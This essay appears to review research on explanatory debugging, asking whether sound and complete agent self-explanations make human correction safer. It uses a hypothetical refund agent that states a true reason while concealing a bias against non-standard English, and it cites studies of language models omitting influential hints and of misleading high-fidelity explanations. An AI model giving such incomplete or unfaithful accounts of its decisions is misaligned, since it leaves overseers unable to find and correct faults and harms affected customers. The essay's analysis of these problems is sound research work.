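# Soundness and completeness of agents' self-explanations as a basis for human correction

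## How people correct a learned system through its explanations

Explanatory debugging is a method for ordinary users to correct software that has learned its behaviour from data. The software explains how it reached a decision, and the user corrects the software by correcting that explanation. Researchers at Oregon State University and City University London developed the method from about 2009, for programs such as email sorters and music recommenders. They came to hold that an explanation should be sound, meaning that each statement in it is true of the system, and complete, meaning that it covers everything that drives the system's behaviour.

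Learned agents raise the same issue with more at stake. A learned agent makes decisions or acts for a user, and its behaviour comes from training on data or feedback. Many now run on language models, which can produce fluent explanations of their own decisions on request. People may change the agent based on these explanations. Sound and complete explanations may not make those changes safer, because a safe change depends on other things besides a true explanation.

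### Debugging by the person who uses the system

End-user programming is programming by people who are not programmers by trade, such as an accountant who writes spreadsheet formulas. Researchers call finding the mistakes in these programs end-user debugging. Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, extended the idea to programs that no person had written. They treated whatever a system has learned from its user as a program that can have bugs. For example, a spam filter that adapts to one person's mail keeps changing on that person's computer after the developers have finished with it, so only the user is there to fix it if it goes wrong.

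The user is often the only competent judge of a learned program. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) points out that a specialist cannot repair a separate program for every individual, and that only the person the program learned from can tell whether it is correct. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) accordingly defines debugging as deliberately adjusting the agent's reasoning, after its initial training, to bring it closer to what the user expects.

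The argument is weaker for an agent that a company runs for thousands of customers, since the company can usually ask the developer for help. It still partly holds, because the people who run the agent know what they want from it and the developer may not.

### Explaining a mistake instead of marking it

Many systems that learn from their users accept only a label or a rating. The user marks a message as junk or gives a song two stars, and the system treats this as one more training example. Kulesza and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the user may "scold" a spam filter but cannot tell it why it was wrong.

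When a user corrects only a system's output, the system isn't given the reason for the correction. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants email from her colleague Bob to go into the sports folder if it mentions hockey, into the project folder if it concerns their current work, and otherwise into a folder for Bob. When Alice moves a hockey message from Bob into the sports folder, the system may learn that hockey messages belong there, or that Bob's messages do. More examples would eventually resolve the ambiguity, but the hockey season may be over by then. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) adds that extra examples may not fix the particular misbehaviour the user cares about.

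Explanatory debugging lets the user supply the reason for a correction. In an example from Kulesza and colleagues, who built an email sorter that works this way in 2009, a user notices that the sorter is about to file a message about computer systems under "Resumes" and asks why it will not go under "Systems". The sorter displays a chart with bars for each word it knows, and the position of each bar shows the probability that the word occurs in messages from a given folder. The user sees that "please" has the same weight for both folders, disagrees, and drags the "Systems" bar down. The sorter immediately recalculates its prediction for every message in the inbox and highlights the ones that changed. The message still goes to "Resumes", so the user has to look for another word to adjust. The researchers regarded the chart as the learned program's source code because nothing else represented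 the program in a form a person could read. For the same reason, they rejected versions of the chart that omitted details.

These richer corrections did not reliably work better than plain labels. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, collected suggestions from 13 people on how to improve an email classifier. In one experiment they added the suggestions about words and weights to a classifier as constraints. It sorted new messages less accurately than a classifier trained only on the same people's corrected folder labels. The gap was 5 per cent or about 3 per cent, depending on the kind of explanation people had seen. Some people had recommended words the classifier already relied on, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news, and some of the constraints made the classifier worse. The test was small, with feedback on at most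 11 messages.

The 2010 study by Kulesza and colleagues had better results, but only with one of the four versions of the program it tested. Its 74 participants corrected a program that sorted segments of research transcripts into categories. All four versions explained their predictions and accepted explanations from the participants. The researchers compared each corrected program with one that had received only the participants' label changes. The version that also displayed its confidence and the balance of its predictions across categories scored 18 per cent higher on average than the label-only program on a standard accuracy measure, though individual results ranged from 33 per cent worse to 204 per cent better. With the other three versions, accuracy did not change significantly, and many of the participants' changes made the program less accurate.

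### Learned systems with readable parts

These early programs learned from data, which makes their explanations a better guide to modern systems than if they had followed hand-written rules. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, built a music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 people. It found the listeners nearest in taste to each participant, then picked songs using 100 decision trees, which are learned sequences of tests on features such as tempo. The email sorters used naive Bayes, a statistical method that learns from examples how common each folder is and how probable each word is within it. To classify a message, the method multiplies these probabilities for each folder and picks the folder with the highest product. The explicit rules that Stumpf and colleagues showed people were also learned by an algorithm from sorted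 mail.

Unlike a language model, these systems had parts that a person could read and name. A weight in the email sorter corresponded to a word, and a test in a decision tree concerned a song's tempo or energy. There were many parts (the sorter had weights for thousands of words), but each one meant something to the user.

The designers also chose models that were easier to explain. Kulesza and colleagues picked naive Bayes in 2009 partly for this reason, and they said that the predictions of neural networks, which include language models, are much harder to explain. The early studies therefore show what people can do with sound and complete explanations when the designer can choose a system that allows them. They do not establish whether anyone can get such explanations from a system chosen for its abilities.

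### A refund agent with an unstated reason

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests and leaves purchases between 30 and 60 days old to the agent's judgement. The agent rejects a request, explaining that the purchase was 45 days old. The age did count against the request, but so did the customer's non-standard English, which the agent did not mention. The agent would have granted the refund if the customer had described the same purchase in more standard English.

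*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for detecting influences that language models leave out of their stated reasons. One of its tests varied language fluency in a hiring task across four models, and none of the fluency effects passed the strictest statistical filter. The fault in the refund case is therefore possible but undocumented.

The manager who reviews the rejection sees only the age of the purchase. If the manager thinks 45 days is a fair reason to refuse, they don't correct the agent. If they think it is too strict, they tell the agent to be more lenient about age. The shop then pays out on more old purchases, including some it would rather refuse, and customers with non-standard English still do worse than others with the same claim.

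### Five conditions for a safe correction

The manager's correction can go wrong at five points, and a safe correction has to get past all of them:

1. The explanation describes what drives the behaviour.
2. The user understands the explanation.
3. The user recognises the fault, meaning the cause inside the system and not merely the wrong decision it led to.
4. The correction aims at that fault.
5. The behaviour changes as the user intended, without unnoticed harm elsewhere.

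Soundness and completeness together make up the first condition. The agent's statement about the 45 days is sound, but it misleads the manager because it is incomplete. The two principles affect understanding, recognition and aim only indirectly, by giving the user the right information, which the user still has to interpret and use.

Understanding can fail even when the explanation is accurate. In a preliminary study with nine students, Kulesza and colleagues found in 2010 that explanations gave people a richer picture of how a program might classify text. Five of the nine came to realise that it worked with probabilities, but they tended to read the probabilities as fixed rules. Stumpf and colleagues tested explanations that pointed to the most similar earlier email. Only 4 of their 13 participants could then predict where the classifier would put a new message, and only three came close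 to saying why. Misunderstanding matters more once people can act on it, and the position paper *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) argues that control over a model may be dangerous without a proper grasp of how it works.

To recognise a fault, the user must notice a bad decision and then find its cause. People notice bad decisions fairly well. Stumpf and colleagues found that participants disagreed with the classifier on 28 per cent of messages and were right on 22 per cent, judged by how the mail's original owner had filed it. Finding the cause is harder, and an incomplete explanation can mislead the user about it. One participant objected that the classifier had relied on only the keyword "points", but it had used all the words in the message. The explanation had shown only the strongest words that the message shared with an earlier email. A correction based on this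 objection would have changed the classifier to fix a defect that was only in the explanation.

In the 2009 study of the email sorter, Kulesza and colleagues watched 11 pairs of students work with the bar chart for 40 minutes. Each pair ran into 29 obstacles on average. The most common, at about 41 per cent, was uncertainty over which word or message to change. The researchers had designed the chart to be sound and complete, so a lack of either is unlikely to have caused this uncertainty. Completeness may even have added to it, since a chart of every word offers thousands of places to intervene and little guidance on which of them matter.

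Neither principle secures the fifth condition, because an explanation describes the system as it was when it made the decision, whereas the result of a correction depends on how the system responds to it. *Digging into user control* (2020) distinguishes poor adherence, where the system doesn't take up the user's input as expected, from instability, where it makes other changes that nobody asked for. Its 100 participants, who were organising documents with the help of a learned model, disliked poor adherence more consistently than instability. Some welcomed unexpected changes that turned up something interesting. Welcoming such changes is reasonable when organising documents but risky when deciding refunds. If the refund agent is told to ignore how customers write, it might keep marking them down for it, or it might start approving claims with no receipt.

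The email sorter did well on adherence because it used naive Bayes, which let it set a word's weight to almost exactly the value the user chose. Kulesza and colleagues explained in 2011 that they had rejected another method because it blended the user's value with its own and so seemed not to follow the user's instructions. Changing a word's weight still had side effects, because the same word can occur in many messages.

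A complete explanation might let users foresee such effects, but people do not always understand or use the information. Some versions of the 2010 program displayed how many segments each rule could affect, and participants mostly rated the figure unhelpful. "The number in the circle means nothing to me," one of them told Kulesza and colleagues. Letting users undo a change is a more dependable protection. Kulesza and colleagues made this a principle of the method in 2015 because users' feedback may make predictions worse.

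### What counts as safer

Correcting a system through its explanations is safer than correcting it from its outputs alone if people leave fewer serious faults in place and make fewer harmful changes. Both conditions are necessary, because a manager who never changes the refund agent makes no harmful changes, but every fault remains. A manager who rewrites its instructions after each complaint may remove some faults and introduce others.

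It is also harder than it may seem for explanations to help more than outputs alone. A manager with no explanations could compare the accepted and rejected requests and notice how many of the rejected ones are in non-standard English. An explanation that mentions only the age of the purchase could discourage the manager from making that comparison.

The early studies measured a program's average accuracy or its user's satisfaction, not safety in this sense. User satisfaction is nearly all that matters for a music station or a set of mail folders. But the manager's satisfaction doesn't show whether the refund agent is safe, because the fault harms the customer. Average accuracy can also mislead. After a correction, the agent may decide more requests correctly but still refuse the same minority of customers because of how they write.

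## What makes an explanation sound, complete or merely plausible

Soundness and completeness are terms from formal logic. A deductive system, a set of rules for deriving statements, is sound if every statement it can derive is true. It is complete if it can derive every true statement. Kulesza and colleagues applied the two ideas to explanations in 2013. They defined soundness ("nothing but the truth") as "the extent to which each component of an explanation's content is truthful" about the underlying system, and completeness ("the whole truth") as the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system.

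They separated soundness from completeness because a designer can choose each independently. An explanation is less sound if it presents a set of rules when the system adds up weights. If a music recommender relies on fifteen similar listeners and its explanation shows only five, the explanation is less complete, although everything in it is true.

The analogy with logic is loose. A single false theorem makes a deductive system unsound, whereas an explanation can be more or less sound. In logic, "every true statement" also has a definite meaning, because the formal language fixes which statements exist. There is no such fixed language for describing a learned agent. A person can describe it in terms of numerical weights, words, or customers and purchases, and each vocabulary allows different true statements.

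### Counting true reasons

A small calculation illustrates how soundness and completeness differ, though it is not a measure from the early studies. Suppose four factors drive a decision, and the explanation names three factors, two of which are real. Soundness is the share of named factors that are real, 2/3, and completeness is the share of real factors that are named, 2/4. People who evaluate search engines call these fractions precision and recall.

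The refusal in the refund example had two causes, the age of the purchase and the customer's non-standard English. The table scores four explanations the agent might give, assuming the state of the packaging played no part.

| Reasons the agent gives | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase was 45 days old | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| The purchase was 45 days old and the packaging was open | 1/2 | 1/2 |
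| The packaging was open | 0/1 | 0/2 |
| The purchase was 45 days old and the message was in non-standard English | 2/2 | 2/2 |

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, gives similar examples. A heat map, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered, may mark only one of several relevant features, or it may mark all of them along with some irrelevant ones. The review notes that soundness and completeness are hard to evaluate separately in practice. To calculate either fraction, an evaluator has to know which factors actually drove the decision, and a user who already knew that would have little need for the explanation.

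Counting also treats all factors as equal. If the customer's English accounted for nine tenths of the refusal, a completeness of 1/2 would overstate how much an explanation that mentioned only the age had covered. The score also depends on how someone divides up the factors. If someone splits "non-standard English" into spelling, grammar and word choice, the refusal has four factors instead of two, and the completeness of the age-only explanation falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although neither the agent nor its explanation has changed.

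### Faithful, convincing and correct

Language model researchers usually use the term "faithfulness", which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers differ on whether faithfulness includes completeness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses soundness, faithfulness and correctness to mean the same thing, that the explanation identifies the true cause. *Unifying VXAI* uses "fidelity" for correctness and completeness together.

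The difference affects how people read test results. Under a common test, a language model's reasoning trace counts as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the model's answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because a network's computation is spread over a great many parts and any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. Leaving out a factor does differ from misreporting one. But the refund agent's manager goes wrong because of an omission, so for the purpose of correction an incomplete explanation can be as bad as a false one.

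Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, it loses information, and a critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the reasoning. They would prefer researchers to establish when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, perhaps for one task or one group of similar inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

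Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Its explanations come to resemble the examples, but nothing guarantees that they match the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

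Plausibility, unlike soundness, also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical terms may make a medical explanation convincing to a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. In the refund example, the manager might consider open packaging a good reason to refuse. That explanation would then be the most plausible of the four, even though it is the only one that is entirely false.

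An explanation can help people do better work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights and rejecting the rest, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

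A sound explanation also doesn't need to contain good reasons. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu, who warns against confusing faithfulness with giving valid arguments for the right answer. Suppose the refund agent reports that it refused partly because of the customer's English. The report is sound and complete, but the decision is still wrong. The manager needs this explanation most because it exposes the fault. But people who judge explanations by the quality of the reasons would probably rate it below the false explanation about the packaging.

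A model can also give a right answer with an unfaithful account of how it got there. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested language models on mathematics and multi-step questions. They found only a weak or inconsistent link between unfaithfulness in the reasoning traces and whether the answers were correct. An agent's record of good decisions is therefore poor evidence that its explanations are true.

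The word "soundness" can cause confusion because it is also applied to users' mental models, meaning their own pictures of how a system works. Kulesza and colleagues used it this way in 2012. A sound explanation can still leave a user with an unsound mental model, as with the students who read a text-sorting program's probabilities as fixed rules. A user may also form a sound mental model without any explanation from the system, by watching enough of its decisions or learning from another person.

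### Types of information and reach

Kulesza and colleagues needed a practical way to judge completeness, and they took one from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who studied software that reacts to its user's situation. Lim and Dey sorted the information such software can give people into types. The early work on explanatory debugging used five of them:

- **Inputs** are the information the system can use. For the refund agent, these include the purchase date and the customer's message.
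- **Model** is a general account of how the system makes decisions.
- **Why** gives the reasons for one particular decision.
- **Certainty** is how confident the system is in that decision.
- **What if** shows what the system would decide if something were different.

The 2013 experiment made explanations more complete partly by adding "certainty" and "model" information to the "why" and "inputs" information that every version had. In 2015 Kulesza and colleagues proposed counting the types of information in an explanation as one way to evaluate its completeness. They also added a "what if" type, because Lim had found signs that it helps people trying to change how a classifier behaves. To evaluate soundness, they suggested comparing the explanation with the system's mathematical model, term by term. This suits naive Bayes, whose equation has a few terms that a designer can put into words,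 but a language model has no equation that short.

Counting types is a crude test of completeness, because an explanation can include all five and still omit the fault. The refund agent could list the customer's message among its inputs, say that it generally weighs the circumstances of each purchase, give the purchase's age as its reason, report 90 per cent confidence, and add that it would have approved a purchase 20 days old. The manager would still not learn how the agent treats non-standard English, despite learning much else about it.

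"What if" is the most promising of the five for finding such a fault, provided the answer comes from running the agent again. The manager could rewrite the customer's message in standard English, submit it, and see the agent approve what it had refused. But the manager would have to think of trying this. If the manager only asked the agent what it would have done, the reply would be another self-explanation, which might be false.

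Other researchers use "completeness" for how far an explanation reaches beyond the case that prompted it. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) includes completeness in this sense in its proposed standard form for describing explanation methods. One measure is the share of all cases to which the explanation applies. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) combines both senses, defining a complete explanation as one that covers all the components the system uses or helps people understand many of its recommendations.

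The two senses can conflict. Suppose the refund agent refuses to refund any purchase more than 60 days old, and these make up most of its refusals. An explanation that gives only this rule applies to most refusals, so it scores well on Sokol and Flach's measure. But it leaves out everything that drives the agent's decisions on purchases between 30 and 60 days old, where the fault lies. A full account of one unusual refusal, on the other hand, may apply to no other customer. Someone who wants to correct the agent needs to know both what caused the bad decision and how many other decisions have the same cause.

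### Explanations simpler than the system

A designer can explain a neural network by training a small decision tree to imitate its decisions and showing people the tree. Kulesza and colleagues consider this explanation less sound because it describes a different model from the one that made the decision. Sokol and Flach would measure its soundness by comparing the two models' outputs. By that measure, a tree that always agreed with the network would be perfectly sound.

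An explanation that people will use to correct a system must do more than reproduce its outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define fidelity as one minus the explanation's average error in predicting the system's outputs. They prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, because features are often correlated and an explanation can reproduce the system's predictions from entirely different ones. To test the effect on people, they built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and an explanation designed to match its predictions without mentioning either. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation instead of the classifier's own rules.

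Someone who corrected that classifier by editing the explanation would be changing rules that the classifier does not contain. The decision tree has the same problem. It may predict the network's decisions well, but a branch that a user deletes may not correspond to anything in the network.

Sokol and Flach exempt a system from the test of soundness if it predicts and explains with the same model, such as a linear formula that people can read directly. This exemption shouldn't cover a language model that explains its own decisions. Although the same network produces both the decision and the explanation, it generates them as separate stretches of text, and the explanation can misdescribe how the network reached the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that researchers should test even a supposedly readable model before they believe what it appears to show.

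An explanation can be incomplete without being unsound. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a model with 10,000 features and an explanation that shows only the ten that best separate one outcome from another. Counted by features, this explanation is 0.1 per cent complete. That figure is far too low if the ten features account for nearly all of the decision. But a fault that affects only a few people may well lie among the other 9,990, because those features rarely matter. The explanation also becomes unsound if it presents the ten as the only features the model used.

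One suggested remedy is to change the system instead of the explanation. A classifier that uses only ten words can have a complete explanation ten words long. This remedy may suit mail sorting, but not a job that needs a large language model.

At the other extreme, a designer could print every weight in a language model. The printout would satisfy both definitions, since every number would be true and none would be missing, but nobody could use it. Mucsányi and colleagues note that people are unlikely to see any meaning in a model's weights and need a summary in terms of concepts they understand. The weights determine how the refund agent treats non-standard English, but the manager could not learn this from the printout, because nothing in it is expressed in terms of English or refunds.

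Kulesza and colleagues foresaw part of this problem, and in 2015 they balanced the two principles with a third, "don't overwhelm". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review that lists twelve desirable properties of explanations, likewise recommends balancing completeness against compactness. This advice is sensible but addresses only length, and the manager would still learn nothing from a printout a thousand times shorter if it consisted of weights.

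### A true reason that misleads

The refund agent's explanation, that the purchase was 45 days old, is short, readable and true. The manager still forms a false belief, because people usually take a stated reason to be the main or only one.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the expectations behind this habit as maxims of conversation. Sokol and Flach connect all four maxims with properties of explanations, and two of them matter here. The maxim of quality, that people should assert only what they have evidence for, corresponds to soundness. The maxim of quantity, that they should give as much information as necessary and no more, favors brief explanations. But a listener who expects a speaker to follow it will also assume that anything left out was unnecessary, so when the agent mentions only the age, the manager infers that nothing else made a difference.

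This makes it hard to decide which principle the explanation breaks. It is sound but incomplete if it means only that the age was one reason, and false if it means that the age was enough to decide the request, since the agent would have approved the same request in standard English. The wording often allows both readings. Calling the explanation incomplete is clearer, because the manager then knows to look for a missing factor instead of doubting the one given. It would help if the agent said that the age was one of several factors, although the manager still wouldn't know what the others were.

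The bail study doesn't isolate the effect of omission on the experts' misplaced trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani left race and gender out of the explanations, but they also had their method favour features that people would like to see, whether or not the classifier used them. They nevertheless concluded that the presence or absence of race and gender drove people's trust.

### Complete for whom and for what

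People do not normally expect a complete explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and found that people select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. He also found that they ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't state the alternative.

What a complete answer contains depends on the alternative in the question. Suppose the manager asks why the agent refused this request but would have approved it from the same customer ten days after the purchase. The purchase's age is the whole answer, because the customer's English is the same in both cases. Suppose instead the manager asks why the agent refused this request but approved another customer's for an identical purchase, also 45 days old. Age can't explain this difference, so the answer is the customer's English. The explanation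 the agent gave is complete for one of these questions but useless for the other.

Whether an explanation is complete therefore depends on the level of description, which determines what counts as a factor, and on the explanation's purpose, which determines which factors matter. For correction, a workable standard is that an explanation should include every factor that would change what the user decides to do, in terms the user can act on. By this standard, it can omit thousands of trivial weights but should include the customer's English.

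Judging completeness relative to a purpose is worthwhile if people settle the purpose before they see the explanation and defend that choice openly. Otherwise, anyone could call an explanation complete by picking a narrow enough purpose. The shop, for example, could declare that its explanations exist only to show how the agent applies the time limits, and they would then have to mention only the age. Once people have settled and defended the purpose, whether a factor influenced the decision is a question of fact, which they can investigate by changing the factor and running the agent again.

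In the early systems, the designers chose the level and the purpose, deciding, for example, that an email sorter should explain itself in terms of words and folders. Lim et al. (2019) offer developers a framework for choosing among Lim and Dey's types, which also leaves the decision with developers. Sokol and Flach would give users more control, including letting them ask for the contrast that interests them. This helps users who already suspect something, but a manager who has never wondered about language won't ask for a contrast that involves it.

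When an agent is built on a language model and no one has specified what its explanations must cover, the model's training and the wording of the request determine what each one includes. The company that runs the agent can require it to report anything about the customer's message that affected the decision. This sets a standard for the explanation, but the agent may still fail to meet it.

The manager makes the correction, so has a strong claim to choose the purpose. But the manager may care mostly about what refunds cost the shop, while the customer wants to know whether the refusal was fair. Mucsányi and colleagues state that European law gives people subject to automated decisions the right to request an explanation, which would give the customer some say. If only the manager's purpose counts, an explanation can pass as complete while omitting the one factor that harms the customer.

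## What the music recommender studies showed about users' understanding

Kulesza and colleagues studied how explanations affect understanding in two experiments with music recommenders, published in 2012 and 2013. In the first, they tested whether people who understand a recommender are better at adjusting it. In the second, they varied the soundness and completeness of explanations and measured what people learned from them.

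### Learning how a radio station works

The 2012 experiment used AuPair, a prototype internet radio service with more than 36,000 songs. A user started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair played music by similar artists, measuring similarity by features such as the words people use to describe an artist's music. The user could rate songs, ask for more energetic music, tell the station to prefer or avoid music that fits a description, or exclude music from a given decade.

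The 62 participants, only one of whom had any background in computer science, used AuPair for five days. They all began with a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and 30 had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, including how it measured similarity and where it got its descriptions. A researcher gave the lessons, and AuPair gave no explanations while people used it. The experiment therefore tested the value of understanding an agent, not of the agent's self-explanations.

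Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Answers scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by the participant's confidence rating from 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 to 24.

The group given the extra lesson scored significantly higher than the group without it, both straight after the lesson and five days later. Using AuPair alone taught people little, and neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days.

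Better understanding should have helped people adjust their stations. For example, they would know that a specific word like "Merseybeat" steers the recommender better than a common one like "oldies". But only the listener can judge whether a station plays the right music, so the researchers had no objective measure of a successful correction. Instead, they asked people to rate how satisfied they were with the playlists and whether the result was worth the effort of adjusting the stations.

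The soundness of people's mental models at the end of the study did not predict how satisfied they were and had little bearing on whether they found the effort worthwhile. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied than the untaught group either.

Improvement in soundness predicted users' ratings slightly better. People whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to find the effort worthwhile, but improvement accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the ratings (R² = .07). The researchers tested nine relationships, and the p-value for this one (.041) was only just below the usual threshold of .05, so the result could easily be a coincidence. The link between improvement and satisfaction was about as weak, and its p-value was just above the threshold.

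Among the taught participants, those whose understanding improved more also made more adjustments. The researchers took this as a sign that understanding helped people correct the station, since the untaught group showed no such pattern. Another possible explanation is that people learn from making adjustments, but only once they know enough to interpret the results.

Users' confidence did not match their understanding. On the first day, the untaught group rated their confidence in their own account of the recommender at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the taught group. By the fifth day, the two groups were almost equally confident, at 5.25 and 5.3, although the untaught group still understood much less. Kulesza and colleagues suggested that the untaught users had convinced themselves they were right. A manager who has worked with the refund agent for months could become confident in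 the same way.

### Four mixtures of soundness and completeness

In the 2013 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues gave explanations of differing quality to 17 people with no background in computer science. Each participant listened to up to eight recommended songs, with paper sheets that explained the choices. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had picked it.

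The recommender worked the same way for everyone, and only the explanations differed. It found artists through similar listeners and then picked songs with 100 decision trees. The soundest explanation sheets described the 100 trees and showed four of them. For medium soundness, the researchers trained a single tree to imitate the 100 and described that tree instead. For low soundness, they did the same with a stump, a tree that tests only one feature, such as loudness.

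The researchers varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and including or leaving out the system's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process. Every group also received a full list of the song features the recommender could use.

| Soundness | Completeness | Model described | Similar listeners shown | Confidence shown | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
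| Medium | Medium | One tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High | Low | 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low | High | One-feature stump | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The medium group had five people and the other groups had four each. The researchers scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10, based on how many correct statements the person made about the recommender minus how many incorrect ones.

The group whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness achieved three of the four best scores, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to strike the best balance. Complete but unsound explanations produced the second-highest average, while sound but incomplete ones produced some of the worst mental models.

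People's trust in the explanations did not match their understanding of the recommender. The researchers measured trust by asking whether the explanations were accurate and included everything important. People who saw the complete but unsound explanations gave the three lowest trust scores, even though they understood the recommender fairly well and thought the explanations were worth the effort. People who saw the sound but incomplete explanations trusted them more but learned less.

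The distrust of the unsound explanations was reasonable. Each explanation from the stump could include only one feature, which some people found implausible. One of them said about loudness, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that."

Participants could barely tell soundness from completeness. Their ratings for accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Those given complete but unsound explanations even rated them slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness, when the reverse would have been correct. Someone who senses that an explanation is poor may therefore not know whether to doubt the reasons it gives or look for missing ones.

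All 17 participants at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One asked whether it used lyrics, despite having read the full list of features several times. Even a complete list evidently does not stop people from assuming that a system uses other features. If they could correct the system, they might waste effort on factors that do not affect its decisions.

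### Is completeness more important than soundness?

Kulesza and colleagues concluded in 2013 that completeness is more important than soundness, and the claim spread well beyond research on music recommenders. Miller repeated it in his review of research on explanation, but he wrongly said the researchers had made the recommendations less correct. They had simplified only the explanations. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) also cites the experiment as evidence that completeness is important.

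Other evidence was scarce. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, found that most studies had not varied the quality of explanations and that few had examined mental models directly.

Compared with explanations that were high in both soundness and completeness, those with only completeness reduced led to much worse mental models, and those with only soundness reduced led to somewhat worse ones. Both properties therefore seem to help. The claim that completeness helps more is based on the difference between two groups of four people, which one or two unusually attentive participants could have produced. The researchers called the study qualitative.

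There is also no common scale for comparing the sizes of the two reductions: one replaced 100 trees with a stump, and the other removed a flow chart and ten similar listeners. A smaller cut in completeness, or a less faithful substitute for the trees, might have reversed the ranking.

The sounder sheets were also more complex. A sheet about the 100 trees showed four of them, each with several features and ranges of values, while a sheet about the stump showed one feature. People with the sounder sheets expressed an average of 7.0 questions and uncertainties, compared with 3.3 for the others. The difficulty may have come from the amount of information rather than its soundness, so a short, readable explanation that was equally sound might have done much better.

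Fewer people understood how the system chose artists as soundness increased, but a missing flow chart, rather than soundness itself, could explain much of the difference. Everyone in the low-soundness group had the chart, which described this process, but half of the high-soundness group did not.

Soundness and completeness were not fully separate. The stump sheets marked the other features as "Not used for this prediction", although the real trees used several of them. This false statement made the explanation unsound, but it also made it less complete by hiding information about what drove the choice.

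The researchers advised designers to reduce soundness and preserve completeness if users don't think a full explanation is worth their attention. This may be acceptable for someone who only wants a rough idea of why a song is playing, but it is poor advice if people will correct the system through the explanation, because they may edit a rule the system doesn't contain.

### True explanations with parts missing

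For safety, the sound but incomplete explanation is the most worrying of the four. A false explanation may clash with something the user can see, as the repeated emphasis on loudness did, but the user gets no such warning from one that is true but incomplete. If the refund agent's manager checks the purchase date, they will find that the purchase was 45 days old and may trust the explanation more as a result.

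Such omissions are a realistic concern. Mehta (2026) tested 11 language models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* and found that they almost never mentioned unprompted that a hint had influenced them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) says that "cherry-picked" explanations, which leave out contrary evidence, can lead people to wrong decisions.

The 2013 experiment supports this worry only in part. People trusted the sound but incomplete explanations more than the complete but unsound ones, though less than those high in both soundness and completeness. They also had many questions, which might have led them to look further. However, the complicated sheets may have prompted those questions, and a fluent sentence from a language model might not. The omissions were also harmless, because the researchers left out similar listeners and an overview rather than a factor that made the system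 behave badly.

Neither experiment planted a fault in the recommender to test whether people could find it. The 2012 experiment relied on people's own ratings of the result, and the 2013 experiment asked people to explain recommendations, not correct them. A good mental model probably helps someone find a fault, but a person could describe the two stages of the recommender perfectly and still miss a bias against one kind of music. Kulesza and colleagues measured the effect of corrections more directly in 2015, with an email sorter, and other researchers have since tested fault-finding.

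### What people infer from gaps

More recent experiments confirm that people read too much into true explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for medical predictions. All the explanations were true of the simple models that made the predictions. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not.

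One explanation was a chart that showed how a prediction would change with two of a patient's features, but not how important those features were. About 85 per cent of participants correctly judged the statement they could check against this chart. But for all four kinds of explanation, at most 39 per cent recognised when the information needed to judge a statement was missing.

People who read missing information into an explanation also tended to be more confident than those who noticed it was missing, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four kinds. As with AuPair, confidence was a poor indicator of understanding.

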